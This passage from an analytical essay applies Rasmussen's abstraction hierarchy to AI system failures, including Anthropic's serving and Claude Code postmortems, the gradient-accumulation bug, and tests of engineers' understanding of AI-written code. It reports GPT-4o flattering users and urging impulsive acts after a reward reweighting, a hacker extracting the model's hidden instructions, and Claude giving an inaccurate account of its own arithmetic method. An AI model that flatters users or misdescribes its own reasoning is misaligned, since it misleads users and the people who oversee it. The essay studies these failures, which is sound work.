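
Anyone with a trained model's file can inspect every weight in the bottom row and still have no idea what it does. A plant operator faces the reverse problem, because the hidden facts in a boiler room are often physical, such as a crack or a patch of corrosion.

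For addition, the levels are complete enough to help an analyst find a fault. Suppose the model answered 98. The analyst would know from arithmetic that the last digit is wrong, and would first examine the route that produces last digits. That would be the right place to look, at least in the case where researchers caused the error by suppressing the features for a final 6.

The second row is the hardest to fill in for most uses of language models. An attribution graph has a kind of balance, because the contributions flowing into each feature add up to its total input, with extra terms for whatever the features fail to explain. But the researchers built the graph so that this always holds, even when the model's answer is wrong, so it can't reveal a fault as the water tank's mass balance could. When the model adds numbers, the rules of arithmetic can be used to check the answer. But when it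 makes a diagnosis, the graph would balance whether the model had recognised preeclampsia or missed it, and it would take someone who knew medicine to notice the difference.

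## How well do the levels describe real failures of AI systems?

Developers of AI products sometimes publish postmortems, which explain what went wrong and how they found the cause. Unlike Rasmussen, who used the Three Mile Island testimony to illustrate a theory, the engineers who write postmortems are not trying to illustrate one, though they do have customers to reassure. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic rejected suggestions that it had not been open about faults in its programming tool.

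### Three faults in one month

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in the software that serves the models.

One fault was in the routing. From 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the machines, sent many more requests to those servers. The share peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August, as the software news site InfoQ (2025) also reported. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went there too. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message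 sent to the wrong server.

Another fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on some servers gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and programs contained obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault affected how the software picks the next token. The software considers just enough of the most likely tokens for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99. To save time, it ranked tokens approximately, which should have caused mistakes only among the least likely ones. But a hidden fault in the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the software drop the most likely token. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.95 as the capital of France, the user could still get a less likely token.

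A workaround for an older problem had accidentally hidden this compiler fault. In the older problem, the software occasionally lost the most likely token because some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit ones. In the 16-bit format, 0.4004 and 0.4010 round to the same number, so two operations could rank different tokens first. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025, when they believed they had fixed the cause of the older problem. The compiler fault then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated things, such as whether someone had switched on a debugging tool.

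Leveson's specifications record the reason for every design choice, but they would not have stopped the engineers from removing this workaround. The recorded reason, true but incomplete, would have been the old problem, which the engineers believed they had solved.

### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

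The routing error was hard to detect from the quality of the answers. Suppose a misrouted request fails 20 percentage points more often than a normal one. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the average success rate falls by 0.16 points. On a test of 1,000 questions that the model usually gets 80 per cent right, chance moves the score by about 1.3 points. If 16 per cent were misrouted, the average would fall by 3.2 points, which such a test might detect, but only if its questions took the same route as users' requests.

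A direct check on routing would have been far more sensitive. No ordinary requests should arrive at the long-text servers, so 8 in every 1,000 would have been easy to detect. An engineer would think of this check by asking what routing is supposed to guarantee. Anthropic instead promised better debugging tools and more sensitive quality tests, run continuously on the systems that serve users.

### A programming tool that forgot its reasons

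Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from 23 April 2026, covers another month of complaints and is just as detailed. The complaints again had three causes, and one of them, a caching bug, fits the hierarchy best.

When Claude works on a program, the software keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can later see why it made an edit. On 26 March, engineers changed the software to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour, to make the session cheaper and faster to resume. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it on every turn after that. Users found Claude forgetful and repetitive. Others complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly, which seemed unrelated.

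Anthropic believes the two complaints had the same cause. A cache stores text the system has already processed so that it needn't process it again, but this works only if the beginning of the conversation stays the same. Each time the software removed some reasoning from the history, the cache no longer matched. The history served two purposes, informing Claude and saving computation, and the bug damaged both. An engineer who knew the history was linked to both purposes would have had a reason to look at it as soon as the two complaints arrived together.

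In practice Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It affected only sessions that had gone stale, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for engineers to reproduce. It also lay where three parts of the system met, and that weakens the case for the levels. When Anthropic later asked its newer model, Opus 4.7, to review the faulty change, the model found the bug once it had the code of the neighbouring parts as well. An older model did not. What the reviewers had needed was at least partly a wider view across the parts, which belongs to part-whole decomposition. (Anthropic knew by then that there was a bug to find, so this was an easier task than the original review.)

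The other two causes were deliberate changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long waits sometimes made the program seem frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users preferred better results, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April. The software had worked as designed, but the company had misjudged how its customers weighed quality against speed, both of which were part of the product's purpose.

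On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". Weeks of testing had found no harm. Engineers later applied Goodstein's topographic search to the instructions, deleting one line at a time and running a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 per cent drop, so they removed the limit on 20 April. They didn't need to know why the limit made Claude's programs worse, and Anthropic gave no explanation.

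### Flattery from a system in working order

ChatGPT could start flattering its users without any failure in the software that serves the model. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, and the updated model praised people excessively, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about a day. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

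OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives the company's explanation. Training already used several reward signals to score answers, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Some invented scores show how this can happen even though neither signal changes its mind about any answer.

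| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| User ratings | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total, if the main signal counts for 80% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Total, if the main signal counts for 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

In the last row, training favours flattery. This can happen even when the gradients are correct, every chip works, and the reward rises as the engineers hoped.

OpenAI had written down the right purpose. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its published specification for its models had a section against sycophancy. But none of the tests before launch measured sycophancy. The existing tests had good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway because of the users' response. In Rasmussen's terms,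 the company treated approval as a sign, a cue to go ahead. If it had treated approval as a symbol, it would have asked what else makes people approve of an answer.

The cause, the weighting of reward signals, is hard to place on the levels. It doesn't belong under abstract function if that level consists of flows that must balance, but it fits exactly under the level's later name, "values and priority measures", which Naikar and colleagues adopted. Lind's complaint about vague definitions therefore applies to the most important entry in this case.

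The explanation is also less certain than the remedy. OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator offered another clue by comparing what appeared to be the model's hidden instructions from before and after the rollback. But OpenAI had rewritten the instructions as an emergency measure, so a difference between the two versions could just as easily be part of the fix as the cause of the problem.

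A less serious case has better evidence. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI described how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, staff found that "goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers, but they were not very worried. Some months later, they noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of the answers but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per answer as the rest of ChatGPT.

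Researchers then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creatures. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. The habit also spread to answers outside that personality, probably in part because the model's own answers were reused as training material. Engineers could have drawn the link from the reward to the Nerdy style in an abstraction hierarchy, because they designed it, but the link to other answers formed during training without anyone designing it. GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, had the habit too.

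### The average of two averages

An older error affected the arithmetic of training. When a batch of text is too large for a chip's memory, engineers use *gradient accumulation*, in which the software processes the batch in small pieces and combines their gradients before changing the weights. The result should be the same as processing the whole batch at once, but in many training programs it wasn't, because they averaged the averages of the pieces. A programmer might make the same mistake when several chips share a batch.

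Suppose one piece has 10 tokens with an average loss of 3.0, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 2.0. The loss measures how badly the model predicted each token.

Faulty method: (3.0 + 2.0) / 2 = 2.5

Correct method: (10 × 3.0 + 90 × 2.0) / 100 = 2.1

The faulty method gives each token in the short piece nine times as much influence as a token in the long one.

A developer first noticed the discrepancy in 2021, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024. Daniel and Michael Han (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, then publicised it and found the cause. They trained a model on batches of 16 texts, dividing each batch into pieces of different sizes, and the reported loss was always higher when there were more pieces. Other researchers had already used more precise numbers without closing the gap, which counted against the popular theory that rounding caused it. The Hans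 then removed the division by the number of tokens, leaving a plain sum of losses, and all the curves matched. Since they had changed nothing else, the division had to be the cause.

The Hans also offered a proof that the faulty method always reports a higher loss, at least in a simple case. The proof assumes every text has the same total loss, so shorter texts have a higher loss per token. If we swap the losses in the example, so that the 10 tokens average 2.0 and the 90 average 3.0, the faulty method still gives 2.5, but the correct loss is 2.9. An engineer who looked only for suspiciously high losses could miss the error.

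The developers averaged the gradients for a reason. In *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, a thread on the forum of the software company Hugging Face, a user asked why the code didn't just add them. The reply was that the loss was already an average over the batch, so it was natural to average over the pieces too. That is correct if every piece contains the same number of the things being averaged. Texts of different lengths violate this condition, but nobody had connected it to the rule.

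Some people doubted that it was an error. In a discussion of *Bugs in LLM Training* on the forum Hacker News, one reader called it "a feature, not a bug" because it gave every example equal weight, while the correction gave every token equal weight. Either weighting can be reasonable, and Fireworks AI, which provides training software, now lets customers divide by tokens or by sequences. But the old method gave equal weight to every piece of the batch, so it treated examples equally only if each piece held the same number of them and the software averaged by example within each piece. Usually, the weight of a text depended on how the engineer had divided the batch to fit the chip's memory, and it is hard to think of a purpose that would call for this.

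Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* now shows the corrected calculation, which adds up the losses and divides once by the total count. The developer mmathew23 later found and repaired a related error in the Hans' software, where some newer models caused the program to scale the loss down twice.

### What the levels add to a timeline

The table shows where six of the failures fall in the hierarchy. The times run from the start of the fault to its first fix, except in the last row, where they run from the first report.

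| Failure | Symptom and its level | Level of the cause | Missing link | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Worse answers (functional purpose) | Generalized function: routing | From load balancing to the quality of answers | 30 days |
| Corrupted output | Stray Thai or Chinese characters (functional purpose) | Physical form: a server setting | From a speed setting to the probabilities of tokens | 8 days |
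| Compiler fault | Worse answers (functional purpose) | Physical function: how the chip ranked tokens | From the workaround to the second fault it hid | About 10 days for one model, 18 for another |
| Lost reasoning | Forgetfulness, limits reached early (functional purpose) | Generalized function: clearing old text | From the history to both of its uses | 15 days |
| Flattering GPT-4o | Flattery (functional purpose) | Abstract function: weighting of rewards | From users' approval to their benefit | About 5 days; 8 to a tentative explanation |
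| Gradient accumulation | Losses that should have matched (abstract function) | Generalized function: averaging | From the averaging rule to the length of each piece | About 3 years |

Engineers could have learned much of this from a timeline of changes and complaints. Complaints about Claude jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, and Anthropic admitted that it had no clear way to connect such reports with recent changes. A shared timeline might have helped more that day than a hierarchy. For GPT-4o, a timeline was nearly enough, because the behaviour appeared with the update. OpenAI removed the update and could look for the explanation afterwards.

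But an engineer going by the timeline of the Claude faults would have blamed the wrong change. The load-balancing change only multiplied the effect of a routing error that was already 24 days old. Reversing it would have brought the misrouted share of requests down from 16 per cent towards 0.8 per cent and reduced complaints, but the original error would have remained. To understand why a routine change had done so much harm, the engineer would have needed to know that each request was supposed to reach a server configured for it.

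A timeline also cannot explain a fault that has always been there. The gradient-accumulation error never made training suddenly get worse. People found it by comparing two calculations that they expected to agree. It is the only failure in the table that anyone noticed below the level of functional purpose. It also lasted by far the longest, because a model trained with the error still learns and its users have nothing definite to complain about.

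The second level contributes most here because it gives engineers a relation to check before users complain. This helps with routing and averaging, where someone can state which quantities must be equal or zero. It helps much less with flattery, because nobody has such a relation for most of what a trained model learns to do.

### Fitting the levels after the fact

The hierarchy has a level for every possible cause of a failure, so being able to fill in the table with the actual causes is not evidence for the hierarchy. The Thai characters, for example, could have come from a damaged weights file, a faulty kernel or a badly weighted reward, and each of those would also have fit a level.

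A single cause can also fit at several levels. The table puts the misrouting at generalized function because any suitable software could do the routing. Someone else could put it at physical function, because a particular program applied the wrong logic, or at physical form, because the requests ended up on machines with the wrong configuration. Each choice suggests a different missing link, which looks obvious to a reader who already knows the answer. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers would have had to find the missing link among a very large number of links that were working properly.

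The postmortems add to this impression because they are arranged by cause. Anthropic's account begins on 5 August, a date no one knew was significant at the time. Its earlier notices, in *Model output quality* (2025), better show what the engineers knew. On 9 September, Anthropic reported two faults and was still investigating complaints about another model. On 12 September, it added that one of the faults had affected a further model. It published the list of three faults only on 17 September.

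Other schemes fit the same events equally well. The blog post *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (2026) compares the Claude Code faults with classic failure patterns from site reliability engineering, the practice of keeping online services running. One of these patterns is the "silent" change to a default setting, but Anthropic had announced the change and the reason for it in a message inside the program. The label seemed right because the pattern was familiar, even though a detail contradicted it, and someone filling in Rasmussen's five levels could make the same mistake.

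Placing a cause on a level matters when it changes what people do next. If flattery comes from a line in the instructions, an engineer can delete the line in an evening. If it comes from the reward signals, deleting the line may hide the problem until the next round of training, so the developers have to change the rewards. But Anthropic would have responded to the compiler fault by switching to exact ranking, whatever level anyone had assigned the fault to.

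A stronger test would use a hierarchy written before the failure, including the links and checks. Researchers could then see whether it included the broken relation, and how many other relations engineers using it would have checked first. None of these cases has such a hierarchy. Anyone who draws the levels of an ML stack today already knows about these failures, and may have included routing and token selection only because they once went wrong.

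## How could one test whether people understand a system at every level?

A team that writes down its system's hierarchy before anything fails can also use it to test its members. The results would show which connections nobody understands, while there is still time to learn them. Researchers could also compare people's scores with how well they cope with unforeseen failures, which would help check Rasmussen's claim.

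### Questions for levels and links

Five levels have four links between them, so a full test needs at least nine kinds of question. This set is one proposal.

| Level or link | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What would count as a failure? |
| Functional purpose and abstract function | How far off can this balance be before a user is worse off? |
| Abstract function | Which quantities must balance or match? |
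| Abstract and generalized function | Which balance would this change upset? |
| Generalized function | What job does this do? Answer without naming a product. |
| Generalized and physical function | Why is this component here? What else could do its job? |
| Physical function | What will the component do if you change this setting? |
| Physical function and physical form | Which file or machine would you inspect if it stopped doing that? |
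| Physical form | Where is it, and which version is running? |

The examiner can keep asking why a component is there until the person reaches the system's purpose or runs out of reasons.

Answers in a person's own words take longer to mark than multiple choice, but they are worth it because people can often recognise a right answer they could not have produced.

### A sample set for a cache

The sample component is a *prefix cache*, the kind of cache the Claude Code bug disrupted. With it, the chips don't have to reprocess a conversation's earlier text for each new message, as long as the beginning stays the same.

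Suppose 200 requests arrive every second, each with 5,000 tokens of text, and the cache covers 4,000 of those tokens. Each second,

tokens arriving = tokens reused + tokens computed

1,000,000 = 800,000 + 200,000

If reuse falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the chips have to compute 400,000 tokens a second, twice as many as before. An engineer who looked only at the reuse rate might expect a mild slowdown.

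| Question | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would count as a failure? | Answers start later or cost more than we promised, or one customer's text affects another's answer. | The cache crashes. |
| Someone adds a unique number to the start of every request. Which balance does that upset? | Nothing matches, so reuse drops to zero and the chips have five times as much text to process. Requests may arrive faster than we can finish them. The answers should still be right. | The cached answers will be out of date. |
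| Why is the cache here? | Without it we would process the whole conversation again for every message, so we would need more chips or users would wait longer. | To store processed text. |
| What else could do its job? | More chips could redo the work, or we could keep the results in slower, cheaper memory. | Nothing. We would have to shut down. |
| What happens when it fills up? | It drops whatever has gone unused longest, so people who come back after a break wait longer. | It gets slow. |
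| Where is it? | In the memory of each serving machine, so a conversation that moves to another machine loses the benefit. | In the cloud. |

Some of the poor answers are true. The cache does store processed text, but someone who says only that has described the cache without explaining why it's there. With enough spare chips, users might not notice a crash, so a crash isn't necessarily a failure of the service.

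### Why links should count for more

An engineer might know that answers must start within two seconds and which file holds the cache's settings. If answers become slow, those facts are of little use unless the engineer can connect them. People can quickly look up a file's location, but if they don't suspect that the facts are connected, they won't know to search for the connection.

A test should give more marks for knowing the links between levels than for recall, and the examiner should mark whole paths. Suppose an engineer has an 80 per cent chance of knowing any particular link. The engineer would average 80 per cent if each link were marked separately but, if the chances are independent, could follow all four links from a purpose to a physical part only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴).

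An engineer who says "I don't know, but I could switch this part off in a test copy and see what happens" is safer than one who confidently makes up a reason, so the test should score them differently. A simple scale would give two points for a correct answer, one for admitting ignorance and proposing a sensible way to find out, and none for a wrong answer.

### Scoring a team

No one person needs to know every link. Storey (2026), in *Cognitive Tours*, uses the term "cognitive debt" for a team's loss of shared understanding, to the point where no one can confidently explain how the system works or predict the effect of a change. An examiner could test team members separately and combine the results to see how close the team is to that point.

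| Link | Product manager | Serving engineer | Hardware engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose and abstract function | Knows | – | – |
| Abstract and generalized function | – | Knows | – |
| Generalized and physical function | – | Knows | Knows |
| Physical function and physical form | – | – | Knows |

The average member of this team knows 42 per cent of the links, but the team as a whole knows all of them. Both figures are misleading because three of the four links depend on one person each, so one person's holiday could break the path. The examiner should report how many links the team covers and how many of those only one person knows.

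Even when a team's members together understand every level, the right people may not talk to each other. In the reactor accidents Rasmussen described, the maintenance crew and the console operator each had part of the picture. The test should therefore include a joint exercise, in which the examiner describes a symptom to one member and watches whether the problem reaches the people who can explain it.

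### What people understand of AI-written code

Researchers have already tried some of these question types on people who program with AI. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized experiment with 52 developers who were new to Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, and half had an AI assistant. They all then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

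Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, reports that the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group was not reliably faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison, but they plausibly suggest that the group without AI got more practice at working out what had gone wrong. The typical developer in that group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical developer with AI.

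Within the AI group, seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, while four who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent. They chose these approaches themselves, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students about a web game, similar to tic-tac-toe, that they had just built. Some students had used an agent that edited their code, and the others had used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples.

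| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is in your program? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The agent users did much worse than the chatbot users at explaining what their code was for, which they would need to know before removing any of it. But they predicted the effects of changes just as well. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their program behaves. The agent users also had more code to remember, since their main files averaged 125 lines and the chatbot users' averaged 83.

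A third experiment, reported in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), used planted errors. Thirty-five students, academics and professional developers wrote one short piece of code by hand and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then introduced errors into both, and into a third piece the participants had never seen. On average, participants found 88.5 per cent of the errors in the code they wrote by hand, 80 per cent in the AI-assisted code and 66.9 per cent in the unfamiliar code. They had finished the AI-assisted task about ten minutes sooner, so for code this small the time saved might justify the loss of understanding.

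Passing tests is a poor substitute for any of these measures. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) reports that programmers adding to existing software worked faster and passed more tests when they used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, but their comprehension did not detectably improve.

### Does a high score mean anything?

People may pass a test from memory. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants often attributed their success in finding an error to remembering the original. They did so for 59 per cent of the errors they found in their own code and 34 per cent of those they found in the AI-assisted code. Remembering the original would not help much with a program they had last read a year ago, or with a fault that was there from the start.

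A test that measures only explanation or only performance can also misjudge people, because they may explain a system well and handle it badly, or the reverse. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) gave ten experienced developers an unfamiliar program and a coding agent, then compared each developer's explanation with the code they had submitted. Explanation and performance agreed for eight developers. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, and the other explained it well but passed few tests.

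The answer key is another weak point, because analysts disagree about what belongs on each level. The examiner can avoid some of this disagreement by grading the connection a person describes and ignoring which level they name. Predictions can be checked by making the change in a test copy of the system. Questions about why a component exists are harder to settle, because removing it shows what depends on it but not whether anyone intended that.

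Qiao and colleagues had three language models grade the explanations and refined the marking rules until the models agreed closely. But models with similar training could make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't make the marking key correct.

The decisive check is whether scores predict how well people deal with faults they have not seen before. One group of researchers would write the questions and another would choose the faults, without seeing each other's work. Engineers would take the test and, some weeks later, use their usual tools to look for the faults in a copy of their system. The test would be worth giving only if scores on questions about links predicted success better than scores on recall or years of experience did.

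Such a study would need many engineers. With only 20, a measured correlation of 0.5 between test scores and fault-finding would be compatible with a true correlation from about 0.1 to 0.8.

The nearest evidence comes from Balepur and colleagues, who later had students add features to their games without the agent. Students with higher comprehension scores did better, even after adjusting for the quality of their first version. This suggests the questions measured something useful, although adding a feature is a different task from diagnosing a fault.

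### What could one ask about Bun?

These experiments involved programs far smaller than Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026, Bun's creator used AI to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines and that the translation took 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to about 64 copies of Claude at once.

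At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far too many for anyone to read as they appeared. Two other copies of Claude checked each change for mistakes. Sumner read much of the code alongside the original, but also relied on checking that the reviewers were doing their job. Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, all passed before Sumner adopted the new version. The port still introduced 19 known bugs, which the team has since fixed.

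Some of these faults, and others that the reviewers caught earlier, would make good questions for an engineer responsible for the code.

| Question | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would count as a failure of the port? | Something that worked in the old Bun breaks in the new one, even if every test passes. | A test fails. |
| Which balance would we upset by deleting this cleanup code? | Memory taken should equal memory returned plus memory in use. Without the cleanup, use would keep growing until the machine ran out. | Bun would start more slowly. |
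| Why does this line deliberately leave memory unreleased? | Another library is still using it and will release it later. If we released it here, Bun could crash. | It is a leak, so we should fix it. |
| What else could do the job of Rust's automatic cleanup? | Programmers could write the cleanup by hand wherever it is needed, as in Zig, but they sometimes forget. | Nothing could. |
| A step works in the developers' version but is missing from the released one. Where would you look? | Inside the debugging checks, because Rust leaves those out of released versions, along with any work they contain. | In the user's settings. |
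| Why does each overflow block hold 64 filenames? | There is no good reason. It was a temporary value. | To save memory. |

The cleanup question concerns a real fault in the old version, which lost about 3 megabytes every time it packaged a program. After 2,000 rounds in one test, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes and the new version 609.

The question about filenames is the most revealing. Bun keeps long filenames in a list, with extra blocks for the overflow. In Zig each block held 2,048 names, but Claude put in 64 as a stand-in and nobody replaced it. Sumner's figures fit a main list of 8,192 names and 4,095 extra blocks:

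8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752 names

8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 names

Some real projects reached the lower limit and also hit an old error at the end of the list. The Zig version had the same error, but a project would have needed more than eight million filenames to reach it. An engineer who assumed that somebody had chosen 64 for a reason would have left that number alone.

Sumner wrote the first version of Bun by hand, an advantage that many supervisors of AI will lack. The port also follows the original closely, and Sumner says that anyone who understands the old code will understand the new. The team could check this by asking its members matching questions about both versions. The questions should cover randomly chosen parts of the code, since people tend to suggest the parts they know. An engineer's score of 30 out of 40 would still have a margin of error of about 13 percentage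 points.

### When no person had the reason

An AI reviewer supplied the reason for the line that leaves memory unreleased and recorded it with the change. An engineer can now read that reason, whether or not a person had thought of it first. The 64 never had a reason that an engineer could read. Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) distinguishes these two problems as cognitive debt, where understanding is missing from people's heads, and "intent debt", where the reasons are missing from the records.

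An examiner can distinguish knowledge the engineer lacks from knowledge missing from the team's records by giving the test twice, first from memory and then with access to the code, its history and its documents. If the engineer can answer only the second time, the team has the knowledge and its members need to learn it. If the engineer still can't answer, somebody has to work out what the component is for by experiment, or decide what it should be for and write that down.

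Asking the AI for the reason is quicker, but it may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the code, much as Claude said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1 when it had used a different method. The engineer should treat the AI's answer as a hypothesis and test it by changing the code.

The examiner could give the test a third time and let the engineer use AI. Some teams already depend on it for diagnosis. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one developer said of bugs that "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". The team then reran its tests. This is reasonable as long as the AI finds the right cause, so the examiner could include a few faults that the AI is known to misdiagnose and count how often the engineer notices the error.
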